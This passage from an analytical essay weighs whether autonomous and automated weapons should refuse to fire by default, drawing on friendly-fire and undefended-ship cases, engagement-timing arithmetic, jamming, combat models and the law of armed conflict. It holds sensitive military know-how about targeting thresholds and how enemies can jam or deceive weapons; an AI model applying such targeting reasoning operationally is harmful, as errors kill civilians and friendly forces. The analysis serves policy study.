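The second Patriot accident of 2003 is the clearest example here of a dangerous design default. It killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the Tornado was lost, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that they would not fire without a decision from their commanders. When a battery's screen showed what looked like a ballistic missile, a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

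The crew had tried to make refusal the default while the system itself was still set to permit firing. The step that prepared the launcher also removed the last barrier to firing. Separate commands for "ready" and "fire" would probably have saved White. They would also have delayed every engagement of a real ballistic missile, and it is unclear whether all nine interceptions would still have succeeded.

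The Defense Science Board accepted that Patriot would need to be largely automatic against heavy missile attacks, but found that much automation a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. This suggests that the default could change during a war. A commander could require approval for each shot when enemy missiles are rare, and allow automatic fire for a few minutes when a large salvo is on its way.

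Human pilots can make similar mistakes. The board counted a third accident in 2003, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

Friendly fire also destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran, which had begun in February. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were dealing with Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. All six crew members survived.

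The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites unnamed officials who said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, not a missile battery, shot down the jets soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwait's airspace. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and nobody has publicly explained why it didn't prevent the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three losses as friendly fire without giving a cause.

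The next known case came on 4 December, when an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes the military's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. It is still unclear whether a weapon hit the jet. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the statement was the military's first public explanation. In the statement, the military did not explain why the mistake happened. The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation is under way.

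Neither case is yet evidence for or against refusal by default. If the F-15E reports are right, a pilot fired, and the question is what evidence the pilot's orders required. If a missile battery fired instead, its operating mode would also matter.

Both accidents followed waves of Iranian drones and missiles, much as the Gettysburg accident followed a Houthi attack. Such attacks increase the share of objects in the sky that are hostile, which is a reason to fire more readily. But defenders also send fighters into the same airspace to hunt the drones. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, commanders had reassigned strike jets to air defence, and the cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him. A crew will overestimate p if it accounts for the additional hostile objects but not for the additional friendly fighters.

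### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

These accidents show how permissive defaults can fail, but not how often, because inquiries follow disasters. If a ship's gun automatically destroys a missile and nobody is hurt, few people outside the navy may hear of it. There may be no public report if a crew almost fires on an airliner but stops in time. The public knows about the second missile that Gettysburg fired mainly because the first one destroyed a jet. Air Force Times also reports that the ship targeted a third F/A-18 without firing on it, which would probably have stayed secret if no jet had been shot down that night.

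The Patriot figures from 2003 are unusual because they include successes. If the nine missiles that the batteries engaged would otherwise have killed more than three people, the batteries saved more lives than they took. But this compares Patriot with no defence. Comparing firing by default with refusing by default would require knowing how many of the nine missiles a more cautious Patriot would have let through, and nobody has published that number.

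Even the official findings are incomplete. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy removed many of its conclusions about Gettysburg from the public version. The armed forces or governments involved also ran most of these inquiries, and they may have preferred to blame a captain or an operator rather than an expensive system.

It is also uncertain how well these accidents predict the failures of newer weapons. Patriot and Aegis follow rules that programmers wrote, and ARI argues that engineers could work out afterwards why they failed, whereas learned systems are much harder to trace. ARI may be too optimistic about the older systems, since the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exactly what had gone wrong with Patriot. Investigators of an accident with a learned classifier would face both missing data and a system that is hard to trace, unless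 the weapon had recorded what its sensors detected, what permission it held and which checks it ran before firing.

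## What refusal costs the mission

People have also died because nobody fired at an incoming missile or drone. An Argentine missile killed 20 people aboard the destroyer HMS Sheffield in 1982, two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors aboard the frigate USS Stark in 1987, and a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, in January 2024.

### Three attacks that met no fire

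An Iraqi fighter attacked USS Stark on 17 May 1987 while the ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq were at war, and the United States was officially neutral. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the attack in a report that the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with many deletions. Stark's captain learned at 8:15 pm that the fighter was flying south over the water, and another American ship kept reporting that it was on a "ship attack profile". Stark's radar had the jet by 9:01. At 9:03 a sailor asked to radio a warning to the pilot, and the officer running the operations room answered "No, wait". The jet turned towards the ship at 9:05, but nobody in the room noticed until two minutes later, when the pilot was launching the first missile. Stark sent its first warning at 9:08, and the missile hit at 9:09.

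The ship's Phalanx gun stayed in stand-by throughout. Its operator had left for the toilet at 8:50, nobody was at the weapons control console until the last two minutes, and the chaff launchers became ready only seconds before the hit. One late warning came when a technician heard the jet's radar lock on to the ship for seven to ten seconds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The crew had permission to fire. Their orders made each captain responsible for protecting the ship and stated that American forces did not intend to absorb a first attack. But the officer in charge gave almost no weight to the chance that this jet would fire. Iraqi jets had flown several such routes that week without attacking an American ship.

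The captain, Glenn Brindel, kept the gun out of automatic because he thought it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. His worry was sensible, given what Phalanx guns later did aboard Yūgiri and Jarrett. But outside automatic mode, the gun could not protect the ship while its crew were looking elsewhere.

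The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports Sharp's conclusion that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used its weapons properly. Automatic mode alone might not have been enough. The missiles came in over the port bow, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The gun had also sometimes failed a routine test because of a badly connected wire.

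Sheffield's case was similar. According to a summary of the Royal Navy's board of inquiry by Richard Beedall, a British defence analyst, a nearby ship, HMS Glasgow, detected the Argentine jets, but the officer on duty in Sheffield's operations room did not react. The anti-air warfare officer was out of the room, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. Some of the ship's weapons were unloaded and unmanned. Officers on the bridge saw the missiles coming but broadcast no warning. The board thought that quick and correct reactions might have foiled the attack.

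STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* retells the account that Nick Batho, the anti-air warfare officer, gave in 2006. He was recalling events from 24 years earlier and partly defending himself, though he admits that leaving the room was a serious error. His account explains the silence better than carelessness does. For days, ships had reported the radar of the Argentine attack jets, and each time the signal had turned out to come from a British Sea Harrier. Intelligence reports said the Argentines had not fitted Exocet missiles to those jets, so the crew expected bombs and plenty of warning. The ship carried 48 chaff rockets and one defensive pattern used 16, so firing chaff at every alarm would have used them all by the third.

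Tower 22 had only electronic defences, which try to disable a drone or push it off course, so there was no gun to hold back. Four months before the attack, according to The Washington Post (2025), the Army command for the region had denied the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The command also denied a request for a better radar. At 5:31 am an unknown object appeared on the screen while the watch team was following an American drone in to land. The explosion at 5:35 wounded more than 70 people, some of them seriously.

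Four minutes was enough time to send people to the bunkers, but nobody gave the order. The investigators blamed the watch team for not assessing the object, though the soldiers said they had seen only what they took for birds or distant objects. The crew were on a 12-hour night shift and did not feel empowered to make important decisions. Sounding an alarm uses no force, so it should never require as much certainty as firing a shot.

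These cases are evidence about defences that do nothing until a person acts. No machine in them refused a shot that somebody had ordered. Such a defence is exposed whenever that person's attention lapses. Consent control has the same weakness, and a designer who chooses it for a ship or a base should expect that at some point the operator will be tired, in the toilet, or sceptical after a run of false alarms.

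In a memo of 5 November, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This is useful because a refused request usually leaves little trace unless someone dies. But if an officer's record lists every refusal and no unnecessary shots, the officer has a reason to approve doubtful requests, so it would be better to record unnecessary shots too.

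### How many seconds there are

Stark's crew had about eight minutes between radar contact and the first hit. Many attacks leave much less.

A warship's radar might detect a missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second when it is 20 kilometres away, roughly where it comes over the horizon. The missile would reach the ship 67 seconds later. If the system needs 8 seconds to confirm the track and 15 to identify it, and the operator takes 20 to approve a shot, 24 seconds remain and the missile is about 7 kilometres away. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second would meet it 6 seconds later, about 5 kilometres from the ship, so there may be time for a second try. If the operator takes 40 seconds instead, the missile is only 1.1 kilometres away when the interceptor leaves, and the ship has one chance at most.

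A small drone flies at a tenth of the speed but can be harder to stop because it is hard to detect. At 30 metres a second, a drone first seen one kilometre away arrives in 33 seconds. With the same delays, that is 10 seconds before the system receives approval.

A salvo is worse again. Suppose eight missiles arrive two seconds apart, and one operator has to approve each shot in turn.

| Threat | Seconds to impact | Detecting and identifying | Waiting for approval | Seconds left |
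|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single missile | 67 | 23 | 20 | 24 |
| Small drone | 33 | 23 | 20 | −10 |
| Second missile of the salvo | 69 | 23 | 40 | 6 |
| Eighth missile of the salvo | 81 | 23 | 160 | −102 |

The operator approves two shots before impact, and the other six missiles get through. If one approval could cover the whole salvo, the operator would finish after 43 seconds and the ship could fire at all eight.

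Last-ditch guns leave the least time for a human decision. Phalanx fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile at 300 metres a second crosses that mile in 5.4 seconds, during which the gun can fire about 270 rounds. If the gun waited five seconds for a human decision after the missile came into range, it could fire fewer than 20. This is why ARI would exempt such defences from its proposed minimum.

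Almost all of this delay comes from waiting for a person to give permission. The authorization gate adds very little, since a computer can check a shot against a permission in a fraction of a second. A default-deny weapon that already has a valid permission can fire as quickly as a default-permit one.

### Checks that must all work

Every check a weapon depends on is also equipment that can break. If a weapon needs five working checks, each is available 99% of the time, and they break down independently, then the weapon is usable

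0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

of the time, or about 95%. It is out of action for some 71 minutes a day. With ten checks the figure falls to about 90%. To keep a five-check weapon usable 99% of the time, each check has to be available 99.8% of the time.

Even 99% may be too high. Stark's automatic radar tracker was broken on the night of the attack, and its crew had not test-fired the Phalanx for eight weeks. USS Gettysburg had no data network for about three hours on the evening it shot down an American jet.

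Duplicating each check helps, but the effect depends on how the copies are combined. In the table, each unit is out of action 1% of the time and passes one in 1,000 bad shots, and all faults are independent.

| Each of the five checks has | Weapon unusable per day | A check wrongly passes a shot |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 71 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two units, and either can pass the shot | 43 seconds | 1 in 500 |
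| Three units, and two must agree | 2 minutes | 1 in 333,000 |

The second design makes the weapon more available by making each check easier to satisfy. The third improves on a single unit in both respects, which is why chemical plants often use it for emergency shutdowns. It needs three times as much equipment and adds weight, so a ship can carry it more easily than a small drone. Shared faults would reduce the gain, as they do for any pair of safeguards.

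### Jamming as a way to disarm

These averages assume that faults occur at random, but an enemy can choose when to cause them. If a drone needs approval by radio before it can fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. One jammer can do this to every drone in range, so a weapon that is usable 95% of the time in peacetime may be unusable when its owner needs it.

Horowitz argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted drones. ARI accepts that this is the strongest operational case for autonomy.

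The public figures from Ukraine are rough. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets. Jamming caused only some of these failures; others came from pilot error and technical faults. Jakub Jajcay, who served with a drone team in Ukraine, published his own count in 2025, which showed that his team hit the intended target on 43% of its flights. The rate fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team turned down because of weather, technical problems or jamming.

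The most quoted figures on onboard guidance come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At 15%, an army uses about seven drones for each hit, and at 75% it uses fewer than two. Bondar relied heavily on interviews in Ukraine, which are weaker evidence than a trial of both kinds of drone against the same targets. People who build or fly a new system also tend to remember its successes. Jajcay's 43% for ordinary drones suggests that the 10–20% baseline doesn't hold for every unit. But even if guidance only raised the rate from 43% to 60%, an army would need about 28% fewer drones for each hit.

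None of these numbers measures the cost of refusal, because most of the drones were lost when their pilots could no longer steer them, not because the software blocked an attack. The usual remedy fits easily with default-deny. The operator picks a tank on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself if the picture breaks up. The permission covers only that tank, so the software has to detect if the lock slips to something else, which is hard on a smoky field with six similar vehicles.

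The evidence from Ukraine is a strong argument against requiring approval in the final seconds, but a much weaker one for letting drones attack without any permission.

### Ways to lose less

**Advance permission.** Stark's captain could have given the Phalanx gun advance permission to fire only at objects flying low and fast, straight at the ship, and only while another ship was reporting an attack profile. Iraqi jets flew at least five such profiles between 13 and 17 May. If each had triggered that permission for half an hour, the gun would have been allowed to fire for two and a half hours out of 120. The crew would still have had to switch the gun on and keep its line of fire clear.

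If an American jet flew low past the ship during one of those half hours, the gun could again fire on it by mistake. This risk exists about 2% of the time, but the jets most likely to turn up then are the ones hunting the intruder.

**Shooting at munitions but not people.** A shell or a drone has nobody aboard, so a designer could let a weapon fire at such objects on weaker evidence. This is very attractive for small drones, because a base that shoots down one of its own by mistake loses some equipment. If that loss is a hundredth as bad as letting an attack drone through, then by the threshold formula the base should fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being hostile. Tower 22, if armed, might reasonably have fired at its unknown object even with a friendly drone nearby, as long as no crewed aircraft could have been there.

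The exception is less safe for larger and faster objects, because a fighter and a cruise missile can look alike on radar. Patriot's operators in 2003 mistakenly thought they were firing at missiles. A limit on size and speed helps, because nothing with a one-metre wingspan carries a pilot. Shots fired over a town could also come down on people in the street.

Horowitz argues that it is easier to show that software can recognise ships and aircraft than that it can tell whether a particular person is a combatant, and easier at sea or in the air than on cluttered ground. He considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest weapons to build and test, but says Phalanx has been used safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. That assessment is a little generous, because Phalanx has shot down one American aircraft and hit an American battleship, although it may well have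 saved far more people than it endangered.

Non-lethal responses such as radio warnings, chaff, jamming and turning the ship can come first because they do little harm if the alarm is false. The Stark's orders called for such graduated steps, but the crew began them only about a minute before the ship was hit. If the crew had started at 9:03, when the sailor first asked, the steps might at least have alerted everyone.

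Each step takes time, though, and a crew that must finish one before starting the next can run out of time to shoot. It's better to run the steps in parallel, with the crew preparing the weapon while somebody is still calling on the radio. The gentle measures can also do harm. Missouri's chaff drew Jarrett's fire. Jamming can cut a force's own links, and it may do nothing to a drone that follows a programmed route, as the one at Tower 22 may have done. People learn to ignore frequent alarms, which is roughly what happened on Sheffield.

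**Better identification.** The radar that Tower 22 asked for might have helped more than any change of rules. But knowing what an object is may not settle what to do about it. Stark's crew knew they were tracking an Iraqi fighter but had no way of knowing that its pilot would attack a neutral ship. New equipment can also interfere with old equipment. Sheffield's satellite link used the same frequencies as the radar on the Argentine jets, so the ship was less able to detect that radar while it was receiving messages. And a commander who trusts a new sensor may loosen the rules further than its performance justifies.

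If the link survives jamming, the drone can still send requests to its operator. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a hair-thin glass fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. Jamming doesn't affect the fibre, but trees and fences can cut it. The fibre also limits the drone's range, and its spool adds weight that could have gone to fuel or explosive. Radio links can hop between frequencies, use narrow beams or pass through relay aircraft, but a determined enemy may still disrupt them or trace the signal to the operator.

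A good link also brings back the problem of overloaded operators. The drone can act on a forged approval sent over the link unless it checks who sent it. And a force used to links that almost never fail may not have practised for a failure.

Of these five, advance permission recovers the most for the least money, and it works when the link is down. It also depends the most on a commander's foresight.

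### An adversary with fewer limits

The strongest military argument against strict refusal concerns the outcome of a whole war rather than a single engagement. Horowitz expects a war in the Indo-Pacific to be fought without reliable communications. ARI describes the argument that observing, deciding and acting faster than an opponent gives a side a compounding advantage. If one side's weapons wait for approval and the other's don't, the cautious side may lose the war and, with it, the values its caution was meant to protect.

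A simple model shows how large the effect could be. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Imagine two fleets of 100 drones that hunt each other. One needs live approval for each shot, and jamming cuts 60% of its links, so only 40 of its drones can fight. The other needs no approval. If the drones are otherwise equal, the unrestricted fleet destroys all 40 and has

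√(100² − 40²) ≈ 92

left. It started with two and a half times as many usable drones and lost only eight of them. Small differences in availability can therefore matter much more than they seem to.

In the same model, most of the disadvantage comes from requiring live approval, which a military can give up without giving up default-deny. If the cautious side uses advance permission, so that 80 of its drones can fight when jammed, the unrestricted fleet of 100 still wins with 60 left, assuming every drone shoots equally well. But Lanchester's formula also includes the quality of each drone's fire. If the unrestricted drones waste 36% of their shots on decoys, wrecks and friendly forces, the two fleets are even (0.64 × 100² = 80²). Against a fleet that requires live approval, they could waste 84% and still draw.

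Nobody knows whether unrestricted drones would waste a third of their shots, but an enemy would certainly try to make them. ARI warns that adversaries will feed such systems false data and manipulate their behaviour. An enemy can stop a default-deny weapon from firing by jamming it, but can use deception to make a default-permit weapon fire at whatever the enemy chooses, including its owner's troops. Limiting the weapon's permission to one valley restricts the damage from deception, although an enemy who puts decoys in that valley can still use up the missiles.

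Friendly fire does military as well as moral harm. A fleet that cannot trust its own defences has to keep its aircraft away from them. ARI makes a similar point about the war with Iran, where AI-assisted targeting sped up American strikes and the same operations produced documented targeting errors. It argues that speed, volume and lost communication links make autonomy valuable and also make its mistakes hardest to catch. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the value of autonomy outweighs the risk of those mistakes.

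No link or sensor can completely remove the disadvantage of refusing by default. A side willing to destroy every truck on a road will destroy more rocket launchers, and sooner, than a side that checks each truck. An enemy who knows about the checks can also exploit them by parking launchers beside ambulances. A commander who adopts default-deny for drones over a town accepts that some launchers will get away and that some of those will fire.

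The military case against refusal by default is strongest when the defender is under attack and has seconds to respond. A captain facing eight missiles should not have to approve each shot separately, and American policy already exempts defensive systems of this kind from its extra senior review. The case is weaker for a drone looking for targets in foreign territory, where waiting usually means losing an opportunity rather than a ship. That difference remains when the enemy is less scrupulous, but such competition makes it more urgent for the cautious side to write its permissions before the jamming starts.

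## Legal and moral rules for cases of doubt

A commander who writes a drone's permission to use force can't set its limits on military grounds alone, because the law of armed conflict has rules for doubtful targets. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but many of the treaty's rules bind even states that haven't joined, as customary law.

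### What an attacker must do when in doubt

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects, which covers only those that normally have a civilian use, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object for military action must presume that it is not.

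Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, point out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) that the presumption for objects doesn't cover means of transport. If the valley-road drone can't tell whether a truck carries rockets or irrigation pipes, Article 52 doesn't require it to presume that the truck carries pipes. Article 50 still protects the driver. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, write in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a study of autonomous weapons, that an attack is also unlawful if it rests on an unreasonable conclusion that an object is a military target.

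Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A drone therefore has to keep checking after it has started its attack run, which the robot models described earlier rarely did. But if smoke blinds the camera halfway through the run, nothing new becomes apparent about the target, so the article doesn't clearly require the drone to break off, although a fail-closed drone would.

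The protocol also forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, as long as they don't resume fighting or try to escape. This rule starts from the opposite presumption to Article 50's, because an enemy soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or is disabled. A drone that hunts soldiers must therefore be able to recognise raised hands or a man who can no longer stand. If its software checks only for uniforms and rifles, it will classify a wounded soldier lying beside a rifle as a target.

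### Why the law accepts some doubt

The law does not demand certainty, which would prevent armies from attacking almost anyone they saw from a distance. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Britain applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt". Under Norway's military manual, attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

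The treaty's negotiators wanted a rule that soldiers could use. According to Nasu and Watts, the negotiators replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50, partly to avoid confusion with the formal presumption that protects captured fighters until a tribunal decides their status. They wanted to discourage soldiers from firing before checking whether a person was a civilian, without requiring a formal legal process for each shot.

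This test resembles the threshold formula. Schmitt and Thurnher's reasonable attacker considers the target's military value, the danger to friendly forces and the chance of attacking later, all of which affect M, the harm from a wrongful refusal. But the formula has no minimum threshold. With the ratio of harms in the earlier ship example, it allows the crew to fire at an object with a 6% chance of being hostile. If the other 94% of such objects are airliners, a reasonable attacker would presumably not fire. The law therefore seems to require a minimum threshold when people may be aboard, although there is no agreed number.

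### The American position

When it first appeared in 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected the presumption of civilian status. It stated that customary law contained no such presumption, and that adopting one might demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". It also warned that enemies would exploit the rule by hiding among civilians.

In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its earlier position on cases of doubt in its Law of War Manual. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The Pentagon's top lawyer, Caroline Krass, called this presumption a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and added that the manual doesn't necessarily give the view of the whole government. The Pentagon does not appear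 to have revised the passage since.

The manual's new sentence has the same form as default-deny. If mud on a drone's camera leaves its commander with no information that the person below is a fighter, the commander must presume that the person is protected. But the manual sets no fixed standard of proof for overcoming the presumption. Commanders need an honest belief based on the available information, not on speculation, and they may attack despite some doubt. A default-deny drone with a threshold of 0.95 would probably refuse many attacks that the manual allows.

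Nasu and Watts object that the American presumption is broader than the treaty's because it applies even when nobody is in doubt, and they ask whether it may make soldiers hesitate too long. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both soldiers and civilians. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) finds the revision confusing to implement. These objections concern people under fire and are weaker for a drone, which can apply a presumption in a fraction of a second.

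A machine raises a different problem, because software has no honest beliefs. Articles of War's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) suggests that the duty of good faith would fall on the people who buy, test, install, switch on and monitor automated defences. It also argues that an army that knows about a bias that causes mistaken attacks, and knows how to reduce it, must do so as part of its duty to take feasible precautions. By the same reasoning, an army that knows its classifier mistakes pipes for rockets couldn't simply keep using it on a road full of farmers.

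A presumption that gives way to "available information" also depends on who collects that information. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Hegseth ended the programme against senior officers' advice, that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the Pentagon may partly restore the programme. The United States has also fought a war with Iran in that time, so the cuts may not explain the deaths. But with fewer people looking for signs of civilians, commanders can comply with the presumption and still attack more civilians by mistake.

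### The stricter rules for police

A soldier may attack a sleeping enemy soldier, but a police officer may not shoot a sleeping murderer. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out the standard for police, which comes mainly from UN principles of 1979 and 1990. Police may use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat. They may use firearms mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and lethal force only as a last resort.

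For an armed police robot, p therefore has to be the probability that this person is about to kill or badly hurt someone and that nothing gentler will stop them. A robot that is 99.9% sure it has found a wanted man still has no reason to fire, because the rule for police already prohibits firing by default and a correct identification isn't enough to lift that prohibition.

Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could apply this standard. A robot might misread a tone of voice or a facial expression, and it could not calm a frightened person as an officer might. People might also behave differently in front of a robot, and it could mistake their fear for a threat. These predictions are not based on tests, but the risk seems serious because the robot's presence could cause the behaviour it misreads.

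The American military's standing rules of 2005 use both defaults, evidently because the Pentagon thought the right one depends on the setting. The rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with parts removed, are "permissive in nature" for operations abroad, where commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a specific restriction or approval requirement applies. Inside the United States, and for security duties at American bases anywhere, any weapon or tactic that the rules do not approve requires the Secretary of Defense's permission.

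### Self-defence without a life to defend

The right of self-defence encourages soldiers to fire. Under the same rules, unit commanders have an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent includes a threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. Soldiers should give a warning if there is time, and should use no more force than they need. Before firing at an aircraft, they should consider whether it is in distress, whether hijackers control it and whether anyone is aboard.

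The right of self-defense is less clear for an unmanned drone. The definition of a hostile act covers attacks on American forces and designated property, so a commander may have legal grounds to treat a shot at a drone as one. The moral case for returning fire is much weaker, because the drone saves only equipment unless it is protecting people.

Schmitt and Thurnher build on Arkin's argument that a robot can be exposed to risks that a soldier need not accept. The robot could hold fire until someone shoots at it, or even be sacrificed to reveal an enemy fighter, which would greatly reduce the doubt about its target.

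In the earlier example, where the drone put p at 0.9 for a truck, holding fire had an expected loss of 0.9, counting a missed target as 1. Suppose the drone could instead fly low enough to be sure, with a one in five chance of being shot down first. The expected loss is then 0.18 from missing the target, plus a fifth of the harm from losing the aircraft. If losing the drone is as bad as missing one target, the total is 0.38, so it should take the closer look. If the aircraft had a crew, and losing them was as bad as missing 20 targets, the total would be 4.18, so the pilot should stay away and hold fire.

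The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the weapon and its crew. A closer look that would be too dangerous for a pilot may be feasible with a cheap drone, so the same rule can require more of an attacker who uses one.

Arkin's argument has limits. An enemy who knows that a robot never fires first can take their time destroying it, and an army that runs out of drones may have to send soldiers instead. The argument also doesn't apply to a gun that defends a ship, because the gun protects the crew, who keep their right of self-defence even when a machine fires for them.

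### Killing and failing to prevent a death

Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. If so, it is worse for a drone to wrongly kill a family than to wrongly spare a launcher whose rockets then kill a family. In the second case, the enemy crew chose to fire the rockets, so they bear most of the blame.

The philosopher James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with two imaginary cases. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The second man seems just as bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction does not matter in itself. But both men want the child dead, so the cases don't show that a commander who hesitates over an unclear image is as bad as one who fires anyway.

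Someone who accepts the distinction between killing and failing to prevent a death must still decide how much weight to give it. Suppose a truck holds either a family of four or a launcher that will kill ten people if the drone spares it. If all deaths count equally, the drone should fire only if the probability that the truck holds the launcher is above 4/14, or about 0.29. If killing someone is three times as bad as failing to prevent a death, this threshold rises to 12/22, or about 0.55. If the launcher has only a one in five chance of killing those ten people, the thresholds are about 0.67 with equal weights and 0.86 with the triple weight. Giving killing more weight favours refusal in both cases, but the expected number of deaths from sparing the launcher matters at least as much.

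The moral distinction between killing and letting die is weakest when someone has a duty to protect the people who die. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer does a greater wrong than a bystander who does the same. Similarly, a navy that relies on an automatic gun to protect its sailors owes them a working defence. The 37 sailors killed aboard USS Stark count fully in any moral comparison, and so would civilians in a town that a missile battery was supposed to protect. Soldiers accept some risk for the sake of civilians, which is a reason to ask a patrol to wait before it fires, but a much weaker reason to leave a ship undefended against a missile.

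### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that waging war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people in a way nobody could have predicted, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that prosecutors would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for a system the operator couldn't understand, and that victims would face obstacles in suing its developers.

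Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a person still decides to send the weapon into a particular place with particular settings, and that this decision can be judged reasonable or unreasonable under the law. They add that the decision generally becomes less reasonable as time passes after the last human input.

Their answer works well when a commander was reckless, but poorly when the commander was careful. Suppose a commander uses a well-tested drone within its limits, and it kills a family because of a flaw that no test revealed. The commander acted reasonably, so perhaps no individual deserves punishment. This can also happen without autonomous weapons. According to US Central Command, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed its rules. Governments can still pay compensation in such cases without proving that an individual is guilty.

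Default-deny narrows the responsibility gap because a named person must permit every shot. It can't close the gap when the permission was reasonable but the classifier was wrong. If an unforeseeable fault makes the system refuse a lawful shot and sailors die as a result, there may also be nobody to hold responsible. So the argument supports named permissions, good records and compensation more strongly than it supports refusal.

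### The dignity objection

Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and that a weapon that selects people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data. On this view, the killing would be wrong even if the machine had identified its target correctly, so better sensors would not answer the objection.

Existing weapons make it hard to say which weapons the objection rules out. The crew of a howitzer may never see the people they kill, and a pilot may fire at a dot on a radar screen. A defender of the objection can reply that in these cases a person at least chose the target. That reply carries some weight against a drone with permission to attack any armed man in a valley, because nobody has considered the particular man it kills, but less if an operator picked out that man and the drone only steered itself towards him.

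The people a machine could save have dignity too. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an autonomous weapon may sometimes harm fewer civilians than the alternative, so a ban could put more civilians at risk. Someone living beside the valley road might reasonably care more about the chance of dying than about who or what made the decision. But this reply holds only if the machine is safer, which its owner would have to show.

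The objection also fits default-deny poorly, because default-deny allows a machine to kill once it has a valid permission. If killing by machine violates dignity, a permission doesn't obviously change that. The objection supports a ban on weapons that select people as targets, but it barely applies to weapons that shoot down missiles. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty roughly follows this division. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and regulate the rest.

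### Whether existing law is enough

Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law can govern autonomous weapons without a special default. They separate the legality of a weapon from the legality of its use. A weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians might lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert, but not on a busy road. Commanders must also choose the available weapon that would harm civilians least, unless choosing it would sacrifice military advantage. In their view, autonomous weapons may not be held to a higher standard than weapons that a person operates.

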